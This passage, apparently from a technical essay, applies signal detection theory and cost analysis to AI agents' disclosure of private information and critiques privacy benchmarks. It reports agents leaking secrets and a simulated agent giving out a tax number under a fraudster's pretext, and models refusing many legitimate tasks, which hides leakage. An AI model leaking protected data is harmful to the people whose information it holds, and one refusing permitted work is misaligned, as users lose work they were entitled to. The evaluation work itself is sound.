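The last column comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are needed and the other 900 are protected. The agent shares 58 of the needed items and 32 of the protected ones, so 32 of its 90 disclosures are wrong. Yet accuracy is highest in this row, as it was for Metz's agents when needed items were rare. Readers would think the agent's judgment had become much worse since the balanced test if they saw only its sent messages, but better if they saw only its accuracy.

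An agent's probabilities also become inaccurate when the proportions of needed and protected items change. Elkan proves a formula for correcting them, assuming that each kind of item looks the same as before and only the proportions differ. The correction is simplest in odds. Suppose an agent's estimates are right for a test where half the items are needed, and it gives some item a 90% chance of being needed, or odds of 9 to 1. In a job where only one item in ten is needed, the odds before looking at the item are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. The odds for this item are then 9 × 1/9, or even, so the right estimate is 50%. With a threshold of 83%, the correction changes the agent's decision from sharing the item to withholding it.

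A developer can apply this correction outside the model, which is more dependable than telling the model the base rate. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested language models' judgments about texts. When the prompt gave a base rate, models without post-training (the later stage of training that makes a model follow instructions) shifted by only 6% to 51% of the benchmark amount. Two of the post-trained models shifted by more than the benchmark amount, and a change of wording cut one of those shifts almost in half.

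### Expected cost per item

The costs, the base rate p and the agent's two error rates combine into one figure:

Expected cost per item = p × (1 − H) × C_under + (1 − p) × F × C_over

This formula is closely related to net benefit in medicine and the detection cost function in speaker verification. The following table applies the formula to the agent with a d′ of 2, counting an omission as 1 and a leak as 5.

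| Policy | One in ten needed | Half needed | Nine in ten needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best criterion for the mix | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Criterion fixed at 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Neutral criterion (c = 0) | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Always withholds | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Always shares | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 |

When one item in ten is needed, silence is nearly the best this agent can do. Even with its best criterion, and despite its considerable skill, the agent does only a tenth less harm than one that never discloses anything. With a neutral criterion, it does about seven times as much. Silence is therefore not always a bad policy, and a test should include "always withholds" as a baseline that an agent has to beat. When nine items in ten are needed, silence is the worst policy in the table, worse even than indiscriminate sharing.

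The table also shows when improving judgment is worthwhile. Raising d′ from 2 to 3 would cut the lowest cost in the left-hand column from 0.09 to 0.05. Moving the criterion from 0.80 to its best value would cut the cost by more, 0.11, and might require only a change of instructions.

These figures can rank policies within a column but not across columns. The formula scores every correct decision as 0, although sharing a needed item does some good and withholding a protected one leaves things as they were. Elkan illustrates the problem with a well-known loan dataset, whose cost table gives 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for both correct decisions. A bank that makes one decision of each of the four kinds ends up 4 worse off, and a bank that makes four good loans ends up 4 better off. The true difference is 8, but the cost table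 makes it 6. For the same reason, the agent's 0.21 in the right-hand column does not mean that the agent does less good there than in the left-hand column.

An agent's probabilities don't need to be accurate for a developer to find its best cut-off, as long as the agent ranks items in roughly the right order. Elkan notes that some simple classifiers give estimates much too close to 0 or 1 but still tend to rank cases correctly, and recommends finding their cut-off by experiment. For disclosure, the developer would try each cut-off on a set of labeled cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. That cut-off would suit only the costs and mix of cases used in the test.

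### Asking the user

An agent that is unsure can often ask the user before it replies. Suppose a leak costs 10, an omission costs 2, and a question costs 0.5 in the user's time and patience, and suppose the user always gives the right answer. If q is the probability that sharing is right, sharing has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − q), withholding costs 2q, and asking costs 0.5. Asking therefore has the lowest expected cost when q is between 0.25 and 0.95. The agent should withhold below that range and share above it. Without the option of asking, it would switch from withholding to sharing at 0.83, where either choice has an expected cost of 1.67, so a question that costs more than 1.67 is never worth asking.

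Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient, order a test or do neither. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds and recommended testing only when the probability of disease lies between them. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) found a similar pattern in conversation. Models of when people ask a clarifying question fitted the data better when they included both uncertainty and how bad a mistake would be than when they included only one.

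With a band of uncertainty this wide, an agent with a d′ of 2 would ask about 47% of items when half are needed, or nearly three questions for an email with six facts. Its expected cost would fall from 0.60 to 0.33 per item, but only if the fortieth question of the day cost the user no more than the first. If each question cost 1 instead of 0.5, the band would narrow to between 0.5 and 0.9, and the agent would ask about 26% of items.

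Users also give wrong answers, sometimes because they approve requests without reading them. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a study of robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, gives a rule that allows for such errors. Asking is best when the cost of the question plus the expected cost of the decision after it is lower than the cost of the best immediate action. Suppose our user approves one in ten protected items. Asking then costs 0.5 + (1 − q), and the band shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.94. Nearly all of the change is at the lower end, where most items are protected and careless approvals do the most damage. If the user approves everything, asking only delays sharing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds more generally that a question has no value as information if the answer cannot change what the agent believes, may do or should do next.

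Derner's robot uses a separate program, rather than the language model, to weigh costs. The program estimates from the model's answers how likely an instruction is to be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, then picks the action with the lowest expected cost. On household instructions, its average cost was 0.28 per instruction, against 0.57 to 0.83 for three alternatives, one of which put the costs in the prompt and asked the model to choose. The program had the advantage of 432 labeled household examples. In two new settings, its cost was significantly lower in only 9 of 18 comparisons, though never significantly higher. These results are a fair argument for calculating a disclosure agent's threshold outside the model, but they also suggest that probabilities fitted to one kind of recipient may not suit another.

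### Disclosures that no benefit can justify

Many people would object to including certain disclosures in this calculation. The law may forbid them, the person may have a right that other people's convenience cannot outweigh, or the harm may be irreversible, as when an agent gives a user's new address to a violent former partner. Under an expected-cost rule, the benefit of correctly completing enough forms could offset that harm.

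Averages also don't show how bad the worst outcome is. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) describes a commuter choosing between a bicycle and a car. Both options are worth 25 points on average, but the cyclist may lose 90 points in heavy rain, while the driver never loses more than 50. A rule based on averages treats the two as equal, although a cautious person would take the car.

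The simplest reply, giving the forbidden disclosure an enormous cost, can stop an agent from ever sharing. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the agent must be 99.9% sure before it shares, and few agents can tell 99.9% from 95%. A common way to get a probability from a language model is to ask it the same question ten times and count the answers. With two options and a standard allowance for small samples, ten identical answers count as only 95%, so an agent using this method would never share. Derner observed the same failure in two of the study's six model configurations, where a version of the program that relied on such votes alone never carried out a clear instruction.

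A better reply is to cap the leak rate and convey as much as possible under the cap. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that a cut-off on the likelihood ratio gives the highest hit rate for any fixed false-alarm rate. The agent keeps the same kind of decision rule, but the cap determines the cut-off, so nobody has to put a number on how bad each kind of error is.

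| Cap on leak rate | Conveyance rate, d′ = 2 | Conveyance rate, d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 91% |
| 1% | 37% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 46% |

A cap on leaks still implies a cost ratio, which changes with the mix of items. For the agent with a d′ of 2, a 1% cap gives the same cut-off as a cost ratio of 14 when half the items are needed. When nine in ten are needed, the equivalent ratio is 128, so the cap makes the agent omit a lot of useful information for each leak it prevents. When one in ten is needed, the ratio is only 1.6, and the cap is looser than the earlier cost rule, under which the agent leaked 0.2%. It therefore makes sense to set the cut-off with the cost rule and let the cap override it when the rule would allow too many leaks. Derner tried a version of this, which refused to act if the estimated danger was above a level that let through 2% of the unsafe instructions in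 the calibration data. The program that Derner's selection procedure chose had no such cap, and it still carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. To show with 95% confidence that an agent leaks less than 0.1% of protected items, a tester would need to test about 3,000 of them without a leak.

Someone who holds that a disclosure must never happen will not accept an agent that leaks 1% of protected items. In the normal model, no cut-off brings the leak rate to zero unless the agent shares nothing. The only sure method is to keep the information out of the agent's reach. An agent that cannot open the file with the new address cannot reveal the address from that file, but it also cannot give it to the ambulance service. The agent may still find the address elsewhere, for example on a delivery receipt, and whether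 it recognizes that the receipt reveals the address again depends on its sensitivity.

There can also be a duty to share information. To follow the Caldicott principles on both confidentiality and sharing, a hospital might want a leak rate of at most 1% and a conveyance rate of at least 95%. No criterion can meet both limits unless d′ is at least about 4. An agent with a d′ of 2 will miss at least one of them at any criterion, so the hospital should give the job to a better agent or a person.

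### Hostile recipients

The analysis so far assumes that the mix of cases does not depend on the agent's weaknesses. That is reasonable for a clinic's booking desk, which asks only for the information it needs, but not for a fraudster, who can try different approaches and repeat whichever one works.

An agent that leaks 3.6% of protected items has an 84% chance of leaking at least once in 50 attempts, if the attempts are independent. Besides repeating attempts, an attacker can choose the type of case. In the baseline condition of Ebead and colleagues, simulated holders of private information withheld it in every conversation of one type, but the wrong person could still get it where a real process required it. An attacker would invent such a process every time, so the average over all the types would be a poor measure of the danger. In another of their conversations, a consultant helping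 to plan an irrigation system asked a farmer for private information. The simulated farmer considered asking for clarification or returning to the technical discussion, then gave his tax number as "the most efficient path forward".

The right quantity to minimize against such a recipient is worst-case leakage, the highest leak rate across the tactics available to the attacker. Ranking two agents by worst-case leakage can reverse their order under average leakage. Suppose one agent leaks 2% of the time under each of ten pretexts, and another leaks 0.1% of the time under nine of them and 10% under the tenth. The second agent has the lower average, 1.1%, but an attacker who has found the tenth pretext succeeds against it five times as often as against the first agent.

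The cost rule is particularly vulnerable to fraud when its base rate comes from ordinary traffic. If delivery companies need nine in ten of the facts they request, our agent should relax its criterion to −0.29 under the rule and accept a leak rate of 24%. A fraudster then only has to pose as a delivery company. As more fraudsters do so, the base rate falls, but the agent learns this only after the leaks. A cap on worst-case leakage does not depend on the base rate, so fraudsters cannot exploit it in this way.

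A worst-case target needs a stated limit on the attacker, such as 50 messages and no access to the user's other accounts. Without one, some sequence of messages will probably extract anything from a language model, and every agent will score the same. The target also makes the agent treat honest recipients with the same suspicion as attackers whenever it cannot tell them apart. Checking identity separately reduces this problem. For example, an agent that has called the clinic on its published number can use the ordinary cost rule with the person who answers, and keep the stricter cut-off for strangers who write in.

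## What medicine, speaker verification and security learned from these measures

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived the formula for the best threshold in 1954. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, found that most fields that make yes-or-no diagnoses still ignored it. Commercial weather forecasters had used it since the 1970s, but a drug company turned down software that would have let doctors work out a suitable threshold for its test.

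### Blood tests and cracked wings

The early screening tests for HIV measured the optical density of a blood sample, and a cut-off on that scale turned the reading into a positive or negative result. Each manufacturer chose its own cut-off. Swets and colleagues compare three tests in wide use:

| Test | Infected samples called positive | Uninfected samples called positive | Area under the full ROC curve |
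|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 17% | 0.97 |
| Second | 92% | 5% | 0.97 |
| Third | 79% | 12% | 0.92 |

The first test detects three more of every hundred infected samples than the second, but it also wrongly flags twelve more of every hundred uninfected ones. Since the areas are equal, the difference comes mainly from where the two makers set their cut-offs, and Swets and colleagues saw no good reason to approve both tests for the same settings. Calculating d′ from each test's single operating point would have misled a buyer by making the second test look better, with a d′ of 3.05 against 2.60 for the first.

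The makers had set these cut-offs for screening donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint of blood. Nobody changed them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, or adjusted them for different populations, although the estimated number of infected people per 100,000 ranged from 30 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the harm from each kind of error stayed the same, the likelihood ratio needed for a positive result should have fallen from about 3,000 to nearly 1 across that range. An AI agent that is equally ready to share information in response to a clinic's intake form and a stranger's email has much the same problem.

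Leaving the threshold to each individual can be even worse. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with eddy-current displays. Technicians had reason to report a crack on slight evidence, because a missed one could bring down an aircraft. They also had reason to be strict, because cracks are rare and a lenient threshold would ground too many sound planes. Their operating points covered almost the whole usable ROC space, with false-positive rates from zero to nearly 100%. We expect some of the same scatter among disclosure agents whose developers each decide privately what "careful" means.

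Swets and colleagues also describe ways to improve discrimination itself. In one study, general radiologists from community hospitals read 118 mammograms in their usual way. Months later they read the same images with a checklist of features and a probability of cancer computed from their ratings of those features. The area under the curve rose from 0.81 to 0.87. With the false-positive rate held at 20%, the share of cancers they found rose from 67% to 80%. Or they could have kept finding 67% and cut false positives to 8%. In 1,000 cases, 32% of them malignant, that means 42 more cancers found or 82 fewer false positives.

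A disclosure agent could work similarly. It would rate each item on the recipient, the purpose and the terms of the exchange, and a separate rule would then combine the ratings. The mammography result makes this worth trying, though the gain there depended on specialists who already knew which features mattered.

### Decision curves and net benefit

The threshold formula needs a cost ratio, and people disagree about it. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio as typically subjective, varying from clinician to clinician and from patient to patient. Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to live with this disagreement in 2006. Their method, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* sets out, calculates the net benefit of a test at every threshold that a reasonable person might hold:

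Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Sensitivity here has its medical meaning, the hit rate, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the test calls healthy. The weight w is the odds at the threshold, so a threshold of 5/6 gives a w of 5. For disclosure, w is the cost ratio, and the formula becomes

Net benefit = p × H − (1 − p) × F × w

Net benefit counts each needed item the agent discloses as 1 and subtracts w for each leak. If the loss from an omission is set at 1, net benefit equals the expected loss from always withholding minus the expected loss from using the agent. An agent that never discloses anything therefore scores 0 at every threshold, and an agent with a negative score does more harm than that.

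The next table applies the formula to the agents from earlier sections, assuming half the items are needed. Agent A conveys 70% and leaks 10%, agent B conveys 40% and leaks 4%, and agent E conveys 90% and leaks 30%.

| Threshold | w | A | B | E | Always shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 83% | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.30 | −2.00 |
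| 90% | 9 | −0.10 | 0.02 | −0.90 | −4.00 |
| 95% | 19 | −0.60 | −0.18 | −2.40 | −9.00 |

A score of 0.30 is equivalent to passing on 30 needed items per hundred handled and leaking nothing. E is worse than sharing nothing when the threshold is above 75%, A when it is above 88%, and B when it is above 91%. If the users of a clinic-booking agent hold thresholds between 50% and 80%, none of the other agents beats A, so the people choosing an agent don't have to decide which user's threshold is right.

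The table treats each agent's behavior as fixed. At a threshold of 90%, A scores lower than B, and lower than disclosing nothing, only because its criterion is wrong for that threshold. If its developer moved the criterion from 0.38 to 1.22, A would score 0.11, compared with 0.06 for B at its own best criterion. The table is therefore suitable for a buyer who cannot adjust the agents, but a developer needs to compare them after adjustment.

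Decision curves also settle some conflicts between older measures. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, describes an earlier comparison of two models that predict prostate cancer on biopsy. One had the larger area under the ROC curve, 0.67 against 0.61, but its probabilities were somewhat inaccurate. A doctor couldn't tell from either fact which model to use. Net benefit takes both into account, because inaccurate probabilities put some patients on the wrong side of the threshold.

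With this method, someone still has to choose the range of thresholds, and a developer who gives no reason for the choice could pick whichever range makes its agent look best. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* uses 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% because they are above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5% but below the point at which doing nothing would be unreasonable. Designers of a disclosure test could justify a range for each kind of recipient in a similar way.

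### Fixed costs in speaker verification

A speaker verification system decides whether a voice in a recording belongs to a named person. The US standards institute NIST has tested such systems since 1996, and it publishes the costs and the base rate before anyone submits results. In the plan for its 2024 evaluation, NIST (2024) scores systems with a detection cost function. This is the expected cost per item from the previous section, with P_target, the assumed proportion of recordings that contain the named speaker, in place of p, and with P_miss and P_false alarm as the two error rates. Both costs are 1, and NIST averages the results for a P_target of 0.01 and of 0.005. It first divides each result by the cost of always rejecting or always accepting, whichever is lower, which leaves

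Normalized cost = P_miss + β × P_false alarm

where β is 99 for the first setting and 199 for the second. A system that rejects everyone scores 1. So, very nearly, does one that never misses a target speaker but wrongly accepts 1% of the others, when β is 99.

The base rate assumed in scoring need not match the one in the test. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which about 2.2% of the six million audio trials contained the named speaker, but the scoring assumed 1% and 5%. A disclosure test could likewise include plenty of both kinds of item, to measure H and F well, and then apply the base rate of the job the agent will do.

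The choice of costs can reverse a ranking. *The 2010 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation (SRE10)* (Martin and Greenberg, 2010) gives both the old and new settings. The old settings made a miss cost ten times as much as a false alarm and set P_target to 0.01, which gives a β of 9.9. The new settings made the costs equal and set P_target to 0.001, which gives a β of 999. Suppose one system misses 10% of target speakers and wrongly accepts 1% of other people, while a second misses 30% and wrongly accepts 0.02%. Lower scores are better, so the first system wins under the old settings, with 0.20 against 0.30. Under the new settings the second wins with 0.50, while the first scores 10.1, about ten times the score of a system that rejects everyone.

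Greenberg, Martin and colleagues (2011), in *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation*, report that many systems reduced their false alarms, and suggest that the new measure may have helped to focus research there. This is a reason to publish a disclosure benchmark's error costs in advance and to choose them carefully. A benchmark with a very high ratio of oversharing cost to undersharing cost would probably produce agents that say little. Normalization would at least make these agents easy to spot, because their scores would be close to 1.

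Measuring very low error rates also requires very large tests. The 2010 settings moved the best operating point to a false-alarm rate between 0.01% and 0.1%. Martin and Greenberg cite a "rule of 30", which calls for enough trials to produce 30 false alarms. At a rate of 0.1%, that takes about 30,000 trials without the target speaker. By the same rule, measuring a leak rate of 1% takes about 3,000 protected items.

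NIST separates bad discrimination from a bad threshold by scoring each system twice. Teams submit a likelihood ratio for every trial. NIST calculates the actual cost by applying the threshold that the stated costs imply, then calculates the minimum cost by finding the threshold that would have given the lowest cost with the same submissions. Among the 15 teams in 2021, most of the leading audio systems had only a small gap between the two. The gaps were larger for systems that combined sound and video, mainly because the visual components gave badly scaled scores. In a disclosure test, the gap would measure the harm that a developer could remove by moving the agent's threshold, without improving its judgment. An agent that only writes emails doesn't supply a likelihood ratio, so the tester would have to find the minimum by running the agent under instructions of varying strictness.

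Many speaker verification papers also report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. According to *Design Guidelines for Inclusive Speaker Verification Evaluation Datasets (2022)*, NIST advises against it because most applications need one of the two errors to be low. The equal error rate and the minimum cost sometimes disagree about which system is better. *The IDLAB VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge 2021 System Description (2021)* reports two versions of one system, and the second has a lower equal error rate (2.05% against 2.27%) but a higher minimum cost (0.1313 against 0.1291). The costs differ by less than 2%, which could be chance. Sadjadi and colleagues tested whether differences between audio systems could be chance by resampling the speakers 1,000 times. The best system was significantly better than the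 rest, but the next three did not differ significantly from one another.

### Why most intrusion alarms are false

Intrusion detection systems scan a computer network's records for signs of an attack. The positive response is to raise an alarm, so a false alarm in this field is a harmless event that the system flags. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considers a small installation that produces a million records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so two records in every 100,000 belong to an attack. Bayes' rule then gives the share of alarms that are real:

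| Share of attacks detected | Harmless events flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Losing almost a third of the detections barely changes the result, while flagging a hundred times as many harmless events makes the alarms nearly worthless. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate is what limits these systems. Several detectors he reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his scenario allows, although the best came close to the requirement. Axelsson acknowledges that his base rate is an assumption, and at a site under heavier attack, a larger share of the alarms would be real.

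The same arithmetic applies to a filter that checks an agent's outgoing messages for leaks. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 messages contain a protected item, and the filter stops 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It will stop 9 leaking messages and about 100 harmless ones, so about 11 of every 12 stops will be needless. If a person reviews each stop, the number of needless ones matters as much as the number of leaks caught. Axelsson cites studies of power stations and other plants suggesting that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. He expects a security officer in that position to ignore the alarms. A user who has approved a hundred harmless messages is likely to approve the next one unread, even if it contains a protected item.

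### Skill and suspicion

Studies of phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving up passwords or money, have to separate two reasons for falling victim. A person may be unable to tell fraudulent emails from genuine ones, or may be able to but trust too readily. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, built a 40-item task from real emails of both kinds and scored susceptibility to the fraudulent ones separately from misjudgments of genuine ones. The task also recorded how malicious each email seemed to people and whether they would keep it, delete it or look into it further. A disclosure test can likewise record how private an agent rates an item and whether it shares the item, since an agent may still include something it rated as private in an email it writes.

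*Many phish in the 𝒞* reports that researchers have successfully adapted signal detection theory to responses to phishing, but it criticizes existing models for merging the effects of different persuasion techniques into one discrimination value. A person might see through a false deadline and still obey a message falsely claiming to be from their boss. This is another reason to calculate an agent's d′ separately for each pretext.

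Training can also change suspicion without changing skill, and a test that uses only false material can't show which has changed. Suppose a reader believes 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. After a course on misinformation, the reader believes only 23% of the false headlines, but also only 63% of the true ones. The d′ is still about 1.1, so the course has made the reader more suspicious but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

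*Good News about Bad News* reports a randomized trial of the online game *Bad News*, which teaches players the techniques of misinformation. The game had an effect of 0.60 standard deviations on how reliable people found misleading headlines. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that the game made people better at telling true Indian headlines from fake ones. Both results could hold if players became more skeptical of headlines in general. However, the second result covers only one country's headlines, and finding no evidence of improvement doesn't prove there was none.

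Privacy training for agents needs the same check. If a developer reports that new training halved the leak rate, the conveyance rate on comparable needed items will show whether the agent learned the norms or just shares less overall.

### Missing what is rare

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and that drivers are less likely to notice hazards when hazards are rare.

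Some of that change is optimal under the threshold formula. If the searchers had a neutral criterion at 50% prevalence, their 7% miss rate implies a d′ of 2.95. At 1% prevalence, a searcher with that d′ who wanted only to minimize errors would raise the criterion to 1.56 and miss 53% of targets, well above the 30% that Wolfe and colleagues observed. The searchers' shift looks like a fault because a miss in baggage screening or mammography does far more harm than a needless check. Keeping a neutral criterion at 1% prevalence would be right if a miss were 99 times as harmful as a needless check.

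Attempts to undo the effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one, which inserted short bursts of trials with many targets and told people whether they were right, helped them find more of the rare targets. It also raised false alarms, as a more lenient criterion would. Unequal rewards had some success in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, although prevalence still influenced people more than reward did.

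People may miss rare targets because their attention drifts, rather than because of where they set their criterion. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to that drift. A language model has no obvious equivalent of mind wandering, but it could still become more reticent after a long run of protected items in the same conversation, or after training on examples in which withholding was nearly always right. A test with equal numbers of needed and protected items would not detect either problem. A tester would have to put the same items into both a balanced set and a lopsided one and compare the agent's H and F across the two.

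### Where the comparison with disclosure weakens

A tumor is present or absent whatever the radiologist believes, and surgeons and pathologists can usually find out which. However, Swets and colleagues warn that the pathologist may examine a different spot from the one in the image, and that doctors often confirm a healthy result only after years without symptoms. Whether a disclosure is appropriate, by contrast, is a social judgment on which reasonable people may disagree. The closest case on Swets and colleagues' list is a panel judging whether the documents returned by a library search are relevant.

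Errors in the answer key lower every agent's measured sensitivity. An agent that conveys 90% of needed items and leaks 10% of protected ones has a true d′ of 2.56. If a test has equal numbers of each and the people who made the key mislabeled a random tenth of each kind, the agent will appear to convey 82% and leak 18%, and its measured d′ will fall to 1.83. An agent with perfect judgment would score 2.56 on the same test.

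Some ways of cleaning up the answer key cause other errors. Swets and colleagues point out that drawing on a system's output to write the key inflates that system's measured accuracy. A disclosure test has this problem if the same language model writes the key and takes the test. Swets and colleagues also warn that medical studies which admit only cases confirmed by surgery tend to collect the easier ones. Dropping every item on which human judges disagree would similarly leave a disclosure test with the obvious items, such as salaries and penicillin allergies, and would raise d′.

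Items of information can also reveal more together than separately, whereas NIST requires systems in its speaker tests to judge each trial independently. An agent might tell a manager that the user is away on Thursday morning and, in another message, ask for a reference by Friday. Either message could be harmless alone, but together they suggest a job search, and scoring them separately would record no leak.

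Unlike tumors on a scan, hostile recipients change their approach to avoid detection. Axelsson expects skilled intruders to vary their techniques once they know what a detector looks for. In a large evaluation for the US defense research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the systems. False alarms did not rise correspondingly, but Axelsson suspects this was only because the evaluators varied the attacks and not the ordinary traffic. An agent's leak rate is therefore likely to be lower on a published set of fraudulent requests than against people who have studied that set. A fair test would vary the honest requests as well as the fraudulent ones.

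Honest recipients also adapt, which can make undersharing less harmful than a missed diagnosis. A clinic that needs a date of birth will ask for it if the agent leaves it out. Suppose a leak and an omission would otherwise be equally bad, which puts the threshold for sharing at 50%. If the recipient notices and requests the missing fact four times in five, and having to ask does negligible harm, the average harm from an omission falls by 80% and the threshold rises to 83%. This adjustment is right only for facts that the recipient can tell are missing. A blank date of birth is obvious on a form, but a receptionist who hears nothing about penicillin may assume there is no allergy.

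## How current benchmarks score agents' disclosures

The first tests of how language models handle private information mainly counted leaks. A model could do well on them by doing very little, so later designers also counted refusals and omissions and included legitimate requests. The resulting scoring rules differ so much that the same agent can come first under one and last under another.

### Leaks, and leaks among helpful replies

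ConfAIde (Mireshghallah et al., 2023) is an early benchmark with four tiers. In the first two, models rate how sensitive a type of information is and whether a given use of it would meet people's expectations. In the third, a character knows a friend's secret, such as a rare disease, and has some reason to tell a third person. The model writes what the character says. Panels of five people judged the 270 stories, and a majority favored disclosure in only 9, so a model that never reveals anything would match the majority 97% of the time.

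The fourth tier already looked at both errors. Each of its 20 meeting transcripts contains a secret about one employee and a fact that everyone needs, such as a deadline. The model writes a summary for all attendees, including the employee who must not learn the secret. The researchers counted leaks, omissions, and summaries with either fault:

| Model | Leaks the secret | Omits the needed fact | Either fault |
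|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 10% | 42% |
| ChatGPT | 57% | 27% | 74% |
| Mixtral | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| InstructGPT | 9% | 64% | 68% |

InstructGPT leaked the least of the four models. Its combined error rate, in the last column, is level with Mixtral's, although Mixtral leaked three times as often and most of InstructGPT's failures were omissions. A combined rate is useful because an agent that always stays silent fails every case, but a developer who sees only that rate can't tell whether to reduce leaks or omissions. When the researchers told GPT-4 to reason step by step, its omissions doubled to 21%, but a score based only on leaks would have shown almost no change, because leaks rose only from 39% to 40%.

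The leak rate also depends on how the researchers combined repeated runs. They ran each case ten times. GPT-4 leaked in 39% of its summaries, but for 80% of the transcripts, at least one of its ten summaries contained a leak. Their main figure for GPT-4 on the third tier, 22%, also counts cases with at least one leak in ten runs, so it isn't directly comparable to the 39%.

GPT-4 also revealed secrets in stories where it would have said sharing was wrong if asked directly. It got that direct question wrong in only 6% of cases. Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore tested actions in *PrivacyLens*. They collected 493 breaches of privacy norms from American regulations, research on vulnerable groups, and crowd workers. They then expanded each into a short story and a simulated record of an agent at work, stopping just before the agent's final message, which the model under test writes. In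 one case, the agent has seen in John's calendar that he is talking to other employers, and now has to help him email his manager.

The leakage rate is the share of final messages from which a reader could infer at least one sensitive item. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked in 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39%. Every case is based on a privacy breach, so the right answer to all 1,479 questions about whether the sharing is acceptable is "no". An agent that sends an empty message gets a leakage rate of zero.

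*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) defines an adjusted leakage rate, which is the leakage rate among helpful responses only, meaning those with a helpfulness score of 2 or 3. An agent that never helps therefore gets no score instead of a perfect one. The adjusted rate also depends on who judges helpfulness. The thesis used GPT-4o as the judge and left out OpenAI's models in case the judge favored writing like its own.

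Adjusted leakage doesn't count leaks in unhelpful messages. Suppose an agent answers 100 requests, 20 of them helpfully, and leaks in 2 of the helpful messages and 40 of the others. Its leakage rate is 42%, but its adjusted rate is 10%. Such a leak occurred in one of Goel and Gurevych's tests, where an agent exposed medical information during a calendar action that failed. The adjusted rate also doesn't reflect how often the agent helps, so an agent that is useful once in twenty requests can have the same adjusted rate as one that is useful every time.

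### Leaks among attempted tasks

Goel and Gurevych's benchmark, AgentCIBench, appeared in June 2026 and uses fixed lists of needed and protected items in place of a helpfulness rating. In each of its 117 scenarios, both kinds of item are visible to the agent in a simulated workspace with a calendar, a messenger and four other apps. A task counts as complete if the output contains every needed item, and as a leak if it contains even one protected item. Empty and deflecting outputs count as refusals. Goel and Gurevych then divide the leakage rate by the share of tasks that the agent did not refuse. Four of the fifteen agents show how much this changes:

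| Agent | Complete | Leaks | Refuses | Leaks among attempted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 14% | 2% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 19% | 42% | 32% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 44% | 62% | 22% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 98% | 0% | 98% |

GPT-5.4 is close behind Opus 4.7 on raw leakage, but it refused 49 of the 117 tasks and leaked in 22 of the other 68 (32%). Goel and Gurevych conclude that refusal masks leakage. That is a fair description of the raw score, but how much leakage the refusals masked is less clear, because nobody knows what GPT-5.4 would have done with those 49 tasks. If it had attempted all 117, it could have leaked in anywhere from 19% to 61% of them. The 32% rate is a good estimate for the full set only if the refused tasks resemble the attempted ones.

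Counting only attempted tasks also means agents aren't penalized for refusing. An agent that refused 90% of tasks and leaked in 14% of the rest would have the same leak rate as Opus 4.7, so the rate is only informative alongside the completion rate.

Readers can easily mistake which denominator a figure uses. Goel and Gurevych label their breakdown by type of failure as leakage among attempted tasks, but GPT-5.4's three figures match its raw leakage. They are 28%, 19% and 13%, all below its overall 32%, and an overall rate can't be higher than the rate in every category it covers.

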